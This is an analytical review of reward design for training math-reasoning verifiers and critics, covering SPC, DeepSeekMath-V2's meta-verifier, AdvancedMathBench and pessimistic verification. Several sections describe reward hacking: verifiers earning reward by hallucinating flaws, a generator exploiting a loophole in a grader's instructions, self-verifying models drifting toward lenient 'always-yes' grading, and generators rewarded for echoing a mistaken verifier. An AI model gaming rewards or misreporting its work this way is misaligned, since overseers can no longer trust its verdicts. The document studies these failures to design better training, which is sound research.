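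Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, built a similar game with a different reward for the generator: 1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Unlike in SPC, a real error that the verifier catches earns more than a failed alteration, so training still pushes a weak generator toward real errors. Half of the verifier's training steps came from correct reference solutions, and half came from the current generator and earlier versions of it, which were included so that the verifier would keep catching old errors.

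The labels are weaker than SPC's. A program decides whether a step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could penalise a correct step that uses a different method. Juneja and colleagues measured success by how much the verifier helped other models solve problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier verifier, although a plain average of the scores in their main table gives only about two to three points. They did not report how many errors the verifier caught or how many false alarms it raised. They prove that their game has an equilibrium but say they do not claim to find it.

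### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

DeltaBench is the most informative test of SPC because it differs most from the training data. It contains long reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which explore and revise, whereas SPC was trained on short solutions by Llama and Qwen models. The critic's average accuracy on DeltaBench rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, which Chen and colleagues describe as generalisation to long reasoning.

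The critic's average score rose only because it raised fewer false alarms. Although the game was designed to make it better at catching hidden errors, it caught fewer errors in unfamiliar reasoning. Its recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, while the share of sound steps it accepted rose from 45.9% to 68.2%. With 771 steps of each kind, this means about 172 fewer false alarms and 86 more missed errors.

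The game did make the critic better at telling sound steps from wrong ones. If the original critic had withdrawn objections at random until its false alarms fell to the final critic's level, it would have caught only about 38% of the wrong steps, compared with the final critic's 52.8%. But the critic also became less inclined to object, and this lowered the share of wrong steps it caught by more than the improvement raised it.

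Among 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong, the original critic would catch 32 errors and raise 514 false alarms. The final critic would catch 26 and raise 302. It would raise about 38 fewer false alarms for each additional error it missed, a trade many users would accept. But 92% of its objections would still be false alarms, and the original critic would be the better choice for someone relying on a critic to stop a confident wrong argument.

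The other models' results show that the DeltaBench average is a poor guide to how a model judges steps. The step scorer trained on PRM800K averaged 58.5%, close to SPC's score, but it accepted most steps and caught only 26.8% of the errors. Math-Shepherd caught 98.8% of the errors by rejecting nearly every step.

Chen and colleagues also used SPC to guide solvers as they worked. Whenever the critic rejected a step, the solver rewrote it, up to five times. A false alarm does little harm in this setting because it only leads to another attempt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For the last three columns, the solver produced five solutions and a program picked the most common answer, with help from a verifier in the last two.

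| Solver and test | Alone | With SPC | Vote of five | Vote with PRM800K step scorer | Vote with SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| Distilled R1, MATH500 | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
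| Distilled R1, AIME 2024 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

On MATH500, SPC alone helped about as much as a simple vote, and adding it to the vote gained another 2 to 7 points. The AIME results are weak evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

### Does the game produce subtler errors?

The case for these games is that a generator trained against a critic will write errors that are harder to find. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing three ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model to write wrong solutions. The first rewarded the model only for wrong answers. The second also rewarded a high score from an existing, fixed reward model. The third was a game against a critic that learned at the same time.

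In the game, the critic diagnoses the generator's solution, and a third model, which doesn't learn, uses the diagnosis to correct it. The critic earns most of its reward for recognising whether the solution is right and the rest if the correction succeeds. The generator's reward has the form:

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The main part of the generator's reward is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The secondary part is high when both the diagnosis and the correction fail. A wrong answer therefore gets about 0.6 if the critic recognises it as wrong and the correction succeeds, about 0.76 if the critic recognises it but the correction fails, and about 1 if both diagnosis and correction fail. A right answer gets at most 0.05.

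Five models then tried to diagnose and correct the wrong solutions from each generator. They failed on 27.4% of the solutions from the first method, 38.5% from the second and 56.2% from the game. The first generator wrote a correct solution and changed only the final answer in 31.9% of cases. The second, trained against the fixed reward model, made conspicuous mistakes or openly hinted that something was wrong in 94.6% of its solutions. In the game, 92.6% of solutions had neither problem.

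This supports the idea that an opponent that diagnoses errors leads the generator to make less trivial ones. It is weaker evidence that the opponent has to keep learning, because the reward model was not only fixed but also scored solutions instead of diagnosing their errors. The failure rate is also an imperfect measure of how subtle the errors are, because a model can find an error and still fail to correct the solution if it can't solve the problem. Zou and colleagues also chose the version of the generator whose errors were hardest to correct, which favours the game if they did not select the other two in the same way.

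The results for the critic call for more caution. Other models corrected solutions successfully more often with its diagnoses than with their own, by 17 to 31 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 35.6% to 67.0%. But the critic receives the reference answer along with the solution, so it can detect a wrong solution by comparing the two, which a critic in normal use can't do. Its reward would also increase if its diagnosis gave the answer away. When GPT-4o compared the trained critic's diagnoses with the untrained model's, it rated 68 of 94 pairs as equally good, even though the trained critic's diagnoses led to many more corrections.

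The test solutions also came from the generator that the critic had trained against, so they don't show how well the critic would find other errors. Zou and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on sound solutions either.

### Does the opponent have to learn?

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) gives both roles to one model. In the first role, the model edits a short stretch of its own correct reasoning to introduce an error. In the second, it continues from the corrupted reasoning and has to reach the right answer. The model receives a reward of 1 in the second role if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the rewards for the first role are the reverse.

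At first the model almost never recovered, so nearly all attempts earned the same reward and taught it nothing. Li and colleagues therefore added guidance. They showed the model the original and corrupted versions side by side, had it write a short repair, and trained it to produce that repair when it could see only the corrupted version. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on complete benchmarks:

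| Training | Right answer despite corrupted reasoning | First error found and explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Game without guidance | 34.4% | 28.7% |
| Guidance, with an opponent that does not learn | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Guidance, with GPT-5 as the opponent | 83.0% | 68.5% |
| Guidance, with an opponent that learns | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The critic trained against an opponent that learned did far better than the one trained against the same opponent without learning. But training against GPT-5, which did not learn during the game, worked almost as well. The quality of the errors seems to matter more than whether they adapt to the critic, and a game is useful mainly for getting good errors without a stronger model. GPT-5 also wrote the corruptions for the test in the first column, which should have favoured the critic trained against it. The second column uses an existing benchmark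 of flawed solutions, and the critic trained against the learning opponent was still slightly ahead there.

Li and colleagues present higher scores as their main results, such as 98.7% and 95.1% for the same model, but these cover only problems that the model already solved reliably. The training also included no uncorrupted reasoning in the second role, so a model could do well by distrusting whatever it was given and solving the problem again. That would be sensible for a solver, but it could make a critic raise false alarms, which neither column measures.

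## DeepSeekMath-V2: a second model that checks whether reported flaws exist

SPC's critic earned its reward for rejecting a planted error, whatever reason it gave. A program can compare a verdict with a label but can't tell whether a written criticism is true. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system for mathematical proofs that uses another language model to check written criticisms. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe training a verifier to list the flaws in a proof, a meta-verifier to check whether those flaws exist, and a generator to write proofs and assess its own work.

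### Scoring a proof

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It goes through the key steps, describes any flaws and gives one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the overall argument is sound but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a severe gap

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it refine them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample, and the researchers used these scores to train the verifier with GRPO:

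reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5.

### The invented-flaw loophole

Suppose the task is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A proof correctly factors the expression into (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), checks that the claim holds for 1, 2, 3 and 4, and concludes that it always holds. The experts give it 0, because four examples don't prove a general statement. A verifier that wrongly objects to the factoring and also gives 0 earns the full reward.

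Shao and colleagues recognised that their first verifier could earn full reward while "hallucinating non-existent issues". The generator uses the verifier's analysis to revise its proof, so an invented issue would lead it to try to repair a correct step.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. Experts graded the first verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and its reward has the same form as the verifier's.
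3. They trained the verifier further, with the meta-verifier's rating as an additional factor in its reward:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported flaw is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are valid, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate statements or its score doesn't match the flaws it lists. For the proof above, the rewards would be as follows:

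| Analysis | Score given | Reward without the meta-verifier | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples do not prove the claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, and the factoring is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The factoring is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A real but minor omission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This reward distinguishes the first three analyses, which would all have earned 1 before. It also discourages padding a list of real flaws with invented ones.

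As the last row shows, Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier to treat an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Its rating therefore penalizes false alarms but not missed errors. A missed error reduces the reward only if it makes the verifier's score differ from the expert's. A verifier that finds one fatal flaw and overlooks three others can still earn the full reward.

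Like LeanPRM's step score, the additional factor gives the verifier less reason to object when it is unsure where the flaw is. If its objections to flawed proofs get an average rating of *m*, objecting to a proof that is either sound or fatally flawed has the higher expected reward only when:

chance of a flaw > 1 / (1 + *m*)

With an average rating of 0.5, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%, so the verifier does best by endorsing some proofs that are probably wrong.

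### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

The average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The first verifier had apparently reached some correct scores for bad reasons.

But the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured the rise. Part of the rise may be real improvement, and part may come from the verifier learning which objections the meta-verifier tends to accept, such as ones too vague to refute. Expert grades for new analyses would separate the two. Shao and colleagues had experts grade analyses to train the meta-verifier but don't report expert grades for the improved verifier.

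The average also includes analyses that report no flaws, which get a rating of 1 almost automatically. If these made up half of the total both before and after training, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. If the verifier endorsed more proofs after training, that would account for some of the rise. The unchanged accuracy makes a large shift less likely, but a verifier can keep the same accuracy while raising fewer false alarms and missing more errors. Shao and colleagues don't give separate figures for false alarms and missed errors.

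### Paying the generator to judge its own proof

The researchers noticed that when they asked a generator to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the generator's reward:

reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × self-assessment)

self-assessment = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

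These are the rewards in seven cases, assuming that the verifier scores each proof correctly:

| Proof | Generator's assessment | For the proof | For the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the real flaw | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with an invented flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor error | Correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Minor error | Minor error, correctly described | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
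| Sound | Minor error, invented | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Sound | Correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A generator earns 0.24 more for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof than for denying it, but a sound proof earns about four times as much as a flawed one whose flaw is admitted. The large weight on the proof prevents the shortcut that Yang, Wang and colleagues saw, in which a model wrote wrong answers so that it could label them wrong. A generator that did this here would earn 0.24 each time, but it can do better by attempting the proof, since it still gets 0.24 if it fails and reports why.

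The smaller self-assessment term also helps with problems that the generator never solves. If every proof in a GRPO group scores 0, a reward for the proof alone provides no training signal. With the self-assessment term, attempts that report their real flaws earn more reward than those that claim success, so the generator can still learn to recognise its failures.

However, the generator is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong, which discourages it from honestly reporting flaws that the verifier misses. For example, if the verifier gives a score of 1 to a proof with a fatal flaw, the generator gets a reward of 1.00 for declaring the proof correct, but only 0.76 for reporting the flaw and giving itself a score of 0.

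A later system suggests that a strong generator doesn't need this term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) followed most of DeepSeek's reward design when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but they dropped the term and put all the weight on the proof. They didn't compare training with and without it. Their search also uses separately trained versions of the model to check proofs, so it relies less on the generator's assessment of its own work.

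### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its errors get harder to find and experts need longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, so that they could review potential flaws instead of starting from nothing. Then they automated the review:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
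2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. A program looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

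In a hypothetical example, a proof gets a score of 1 from five analyses, 0.5 from one and 0 from two. The meta-verifier checks each of the three analyses with scores below 1 five times. It confirms the 0.5 analysis and one of the 0 analyses four times each, and the other 0 analysis only once. The proof is labelled 0 if *k* is 1, but gets no label if *k* is 2, because only one analysis with the lowest score is valid and the proof can't count as flawless either. A higher *k* therefore makes it less likely that a proof is labelled 0 because of a fatal flaw that doesn't exist, but it also leaves fewer proofs with labels.

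Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. More analyses make it more likely that at least one will catch a real flaw. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one, and models need fewer examples to learn it. In the divisibility proof, a meta-verifier can test the complaint about the factoring by multiplying three terms. To find the real flaw, the verifier has to consider every step and what the proof leaves out.

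This advantage shrinks when the reported flaw is a step that lacks justification. Whether the proof scores 0.5 or 0 depends on whether the gap is a routine omission or fatal, and judging that can require knowing how to complete the proof. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, argue that a model that can't solve a problem also can't tell how serious a gap is.

In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement between its labels and expert judgments in quality checks, but they don't say how often the two disagreed or in which direction.

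### Who graded the results

For the hardest problems, the final generator writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It then revises the 64 best proofs, using eight analyses for each and favouring those that report flaws. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds are complete. Dang and colleagues estimate that this can cost about $3,000 per problem.

| Test | Result | Judge |
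|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024, a competition for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic problems | 99.0% | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 advanced problems | 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
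| 31 candidate problems for IMO 2024 | Proofs improved with more rounds of revision | The system's verifier |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | The system's verifier |

The first five results are good evidence that the generator can write correct proofs with enough search. People read the proofs, but DeepSeek organised the grading itself, so the scores are not official competition scores. The best human score on the Putnam was 90.

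The last two results depend on scores from the same verifier used to train the generator. In the test on IMO candidate problems, the generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem and picked the proof it had scored highest. The verifier rated these choices well above the average attempt. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can tell good proofs from flawed ones. But they had trained the generator to predict this verifier's scores, so the two could agree even where both are wrong.

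The competition results contain less evidence about the verifier. For the 20 problems that the system solved completely, a proof passed all 64 checks and the experts agreed that it was right. The final proofs for the other four problems had errors, but four is far too few to estimate how often the verifier misses an error. Shao and colleagues say the generator typically identified the real flaws in such proofs. False alarms hardly affect these results, because a sound proof that fails one check only goes back for revision. The researchers also didn't train a generator without the meta-verifier for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how much the meta-verifier contributed.

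One regrading exercise suggests that such models can be lenient. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a much smaller NVIDIA model that solved five IMO 2025 problems with DeepSeek's search procedure. To choose a grading method, its developers had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale regrade DeepSeekMath-V2's published proofs for the advanced ProofBench problems. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained Speciale partly with DeepSeekMath-V2's dataset and reward method. Speciale gave the proofs an average of 73.8%, whereas the human experts had given them 61.9%.

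The same judge graded each proof 64 times and often flagged a serious problem in at least one grading. When the developers set a proof's score to 0 if any grading was 0, the total fell to 57.7%. They chose this rule after seeing the gap, so the new total's closeness to the human score doesn't validate the rule. The exercise also can't show that DeepSeek's training caused the leniency, because it didn't compare the judge with one trained differently.

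### When verifier and meta-verifier share a blind spot

A meta-verifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the verifier. After the first stage of DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a single model for both verification and meta-verification, and they started each new generator from the latest verifier.

If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, none of the *n* analyses will report it. The meta-verifier checks only reported flaws, so it misses the flaw too, and the proof gets the label 1. The next verifier then learns to accept such proofs, and the generator gets full reward for writing them. The same thing happens if the verifier finds the flaw but the meta-verifier dismisses every report of it. If the verifier instead reports a flaw that doesn't exist and the meta-verifier confirms it, a sound proof gets a low label and the generator learns to avoid a valid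 step. Increasing *n* and *m* corrects random mistakes but has little effect on mistakes a model makes every time.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes "always-yes collapse", an extreme outcome in systems where one model both generates and verifies. Such a model is most likely to overrate the responses it finds easiest to write. If training updates both roles at once, the model can also raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better responses. DeepSeek's training alternates between the two roles, which should prevent the leniency problem within a round. The overrating problem remains because the generator and verifier descend from the same model.

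Moshkov and colleagues built a successor from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original, one fine-tuned on proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. The fine-tuning data included 236,360 examples of verification and 52,016 of meta-verification. Official graders gave the system's 2026 IMO solutions 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

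The system's own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, as did a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) that Moshkov and colleagues consulted afterwards. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. The researchers attribute it to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". If so, models from four developers share it. But the excess was only two of the 14 points available on these problems. The system also kept searching for better proofs of both until time ran out, which suggests that neither proof had met its strict rule for acceptance.

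That rule required 16 judgments, eight each from the fine-tuned and the reinforcement-learning versions, all with a score of 1. Moshkov and colleagues tested it and several alternatives on 300 difficult proofs, using the jury's scores as the truth and counting only full marks as correct:

| Who judges | Approvals needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
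| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The rule used at the IMO almost never accepted a wrong proof, but it rejected four out of five correct ones. Based on the percentages, about 177 of the 300 proofs were wrong and 123 were correct. Requiring 16 approvals instead of 14 rejected about 28 more wrong proofs and 27 more correct ones, or roughly one false alarm for each extra error caught. If only 5% of proofs were wrong and the same rates held, there would be about 26 false alarms for each extra error caught.

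Moshkov and colleagues tolerate false alarms because their search can recover from them. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Someone who uses the same panel to review finished proofs has no such way to recover and would face many unfounded objections.

Combining two different versions did help. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of these, while the original model would have rejected only two. Of the two that both trained versions accepted, one had a minor formal gap. The other assumed that rearranging columns would not affect the argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three versions gave this proof full marks eight times each. The outside jury gave it 0, so this blind spot was specific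 to the Nemotron models.

Repeated revision can steer a generator towards such proofs. Dang and colleagues use the term "Cognitive Well" for a search that settles on a wrong proof which both the generator and its grader rate as basically correct. Each round removes whatever the grader flagged, so the remaining errors are the ones it can't detect. Dang and colleagues suspect this is why DeepSeek grades each proof 64 times. One of their examples is an earlier system by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang. Its grader gave perfect marks in five independent checks to proofs for 28 of 30 advanced ProofBench problems, although most of the proofs were wrong. The generator had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions, which is easier to fix than a gap in a model's knowledge.

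Their own system tries to avoid this by taking doubtful claims out of the proof. When a search stalls, a model turns the gaps into separate statements. Fresh copies of the model, which have not seen the proof, then try to prove each statement and its opposite. In the proof with the rearranged columns, this might have led to a counterexample. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the advanced ProofBench problems at about $9 per problem. A model that had the reference solutions did the grading. Because the same model fills every role in the system, the method can test whether a claim holds up without the persuasive argument around it, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

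The reward can also draw on outside knowledge. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a verifier when its findings match flaws that experts have recorded, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no list of a proof's actual flaws.

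## AdvancedMathBench and A0: rewarding agreement with flaws that experts recorded

DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no expert record of a proof's real flaws. With such a record, a model can check whether a critic named the right flaw and reward the critic accordingly. In July 2026, a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities used this method to train the verifier described in *AdvancedMathBench*.

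### What the experts recorded

The problems came from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a student contest and textbooks. Various language models wrote the proofs. To find proofs worth an expert's time, the researchers had the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each one several times and kept those that received conflicting verdicts. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics then read those proofs.

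One problem is to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. The model's proof showed that any shortest curve must be a circle and concluded that the circle is therefore the shortest. The expert marked this step as a fatal error, because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step mixed up two sign conventions, which the expert recorded as a recoverable error, meaning a local slip that a small correction would fix.

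For each proof, the record contains the first fatal error, any recoverable errors before it, a written explanation and suggested corrections. ProcessBench and similar datasets mark only the first wrong step. In the circle proof, the first wrong step was the sign error, so a critic could have scored full marks by finding it without noticing that the argument fails.

The benchmark has 888 annotated proofs. With further proofs that the researchers collected for training, the experts produced about 2,000 annotations.

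### Turning agreement into a reward

The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It reads the proof, the critique and the expert record, with instructions to judge the critique strictly against the record and not to grade the proof again. A reported flaw counts as a match only if it concerns the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. For the circle proof, the rewards would be:

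| Critique | Reward |
|---|---|
| The missing existence argument and the sign slip | 1 |
| The missing existence argument only | 0.75 |
| The sign slip only | 0.5 |
| An invented flaw only | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 0 |

On a sound proof, endorsement earns 1 and an objection earns 0.

Comparing a critique with an expert's record of the flaw is much easier than finding the flaw. When gpt-oss-120b judged the benchmark's proofs by itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. Given the expert record, it agreed with experts' assessments of critiques 96.7% of the time.

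An objection to a flawed proof still earns at least half the reward, even if the flaw it names is invented, whereas DeepSeek's formula would have given an invented flaw nothing. One advantage of this minimum is that the threshold for objecting never exceeds 67%. Under DeepSeek's reward, the threshold approaches 100% for a verifier that usually names the wrong flaw.

The half reward also matters less than its size suggests, because GRPO compares each critique with others of the same proof. The researchers sampled 16 critiques per proof. Suppose all 16 reject a flawed proof, but only four name the fatal error and earn 0.75, while the other twelve invent a flaw and earn 0.5. The four get an advantage of +1.7 and the twelve get −0.6, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

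The problem comes earlier in training, when many critiques still endorse flawed proofs. If eight critiques endorse a flawed proof, four invent a flaw and four name the fatal error, their advantages are about −1.0, +0.6 and +1.3. Training then also makes the critic more likely to invent flaws, though it reinforces this less strongly than naming the real error.

### What each part of the training contributed

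The researchers trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with this reward and tested it on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training. Their main result is a "Rough F1" of 82.1. "Rough" means that only the verdict counts, whatever reason the verifier gives. The F1 here is a balanced version:

balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the share of sound proofs accepted and *b* is the share of flawed proofs rejected. A verifier that approves everything or rejects everything scores 0. Unlike the usual F1, this one does not use precision, so it doesn't show how many of the verifier's objections are false alarms.

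In the table below, each row from the third training stage onward adds something to the row above it.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted only | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted only | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
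| Trained with a reward for matching the expert record | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight checks that must all approve | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Training raised the score by 17.6 points, and the eight checks added another three. Surprisingly little of this came from the reward for naming the recorded flaw, which did 2.6 points better than a reward for verdicts alone. If about half of the 94 proofs were flawed, critics trained with these two rewards differed by about two in the number of flawed proofs they rejected.

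The largest gain came from balancing the data. Most of the proofs selected for extra annotation were flawed, so the verifier learned to reject too often and accepted only 56.8% of sound proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had approved. With these additions, the trained verifier accepted 81.4% of sound proofs and rejected almost as many flawed ones as before.

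The final verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller than the main result suggests, because the verifier made eight checks and GPT-5.5 made one. With one check each, the verifier led by 79.1 to 70.6. The researchers also held out individual proofs rather than whole problems, so the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. When they use the verifier to grade new proofs, they give it a reference solution, which a critic of original work would not have.

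The reward was meant to improve the verifier's reasons, but these tests don't measure whether it did. Results for other models on the full benchmark show that a model can reject more flawed proofs while giving reasons that agree less with the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but when the meta-verifier graded its reasons on the four-level scale, it averaged 55.1 out of 100 across all the flawed proofs, or about 75 per rejection. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% but averaged about 92 per rejection.

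Claude Opus 4.8 also accepted 96.4% of sound proofs, compared with 78.9% for GPT-5.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms occurred because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error. If 5% of proofs were flawed, replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 would add about nine false alarms for each additional flawed proof rejected.

The trained verifier has the same problem. If 50 of 1,000 proofs were flawed, its eight checks would reject about 43 of the flawed proofs and 196 of the 950 sound ones.

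### How repeated checks multiply catches and false alarms

The rule that all eight checks must approve is called pessimistic verification. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied it as a method in its own right in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They reason that one objection should outweigh any number of approvals because most checks will miss a subtle error, but a check that objects usually has a good reason.

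If the passes are independent and each has a probability *x* of objecting, the chance that at least one of *n* passes objects is:

1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ

Suppose one pass catches a flaw 40% of the time and wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time. The last two columns show how many more false alarms come with each extra flaw caught, compared with the row above.

| Passes | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Cost if half of proofs are flawed | Cost if 5% are flawed |
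|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 87% | 19% | 0.4 | 7 |
| 8 | 98% | 34% | 1.3 | 25 |

The first few extra passes are worthwhile. Later passes find few new flaws because few remain, but most sound proofs have survived the earlier passes and can still be wrongly rejected.

Under a majority vote, with five of the eight passes needed to fail a proof, only 17% of flawed proofs would fail, fewer than with a single pass, and almost no sound ones would. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on olympiad proofs and found that adding pessimistic passes steadily improved a model's performance, while adding votes barely changed it.

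These calculations assume that the passes are independent. If every pass gave the same results instead, eight passes would catch the same 40% of flaws as one, and false alarms would stay at 5%. Real verifiers fall between these extremes, because all passes catch certain obvious flaws and miss certain others.

The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* is much closer to the second extreme. One pass rejected 77.0% of flawed proofs and 18.6% of sound ones. Eight independent passes would together reject nearly all flawed proofs and 81% of sound ones, but the eight actual passes rejected 85.0% and 20.6%. They mostly gave the same verdicts, which limited false alarms but also meant that all eight accepted 15% of flawed proofs. If 5% of proofs were flawed, going from one pass to eight would add about five false alarms for each extra flawed proof rejected.

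Having the passes examine different things can make them less alike. In the method that worked best for Huang and colleagues, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. A proof that passes every stage takes seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, the method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. If 5% of proofs were flawed, that would mean about eight extra false alarms for each extra flawed proof rejected.

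*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides a proof by its logic instead of its length. A model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checks them one at a time. Another model then decides which reported errors matter, following a plain-language description of how strict to be. The method repeats this procedure several times and combines the results pessimistically. On competition proofs, it found about as many errors as repeated checks of the whole proof and raised fewer false alarms. On long research papers, it also found more errors.

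### When the critic is right and the record is wrong

A critic rewarded for agreeing with recorded flaws loses reward when it finds a real flaw that the experts overlooked, because the reward treats their record as complete.

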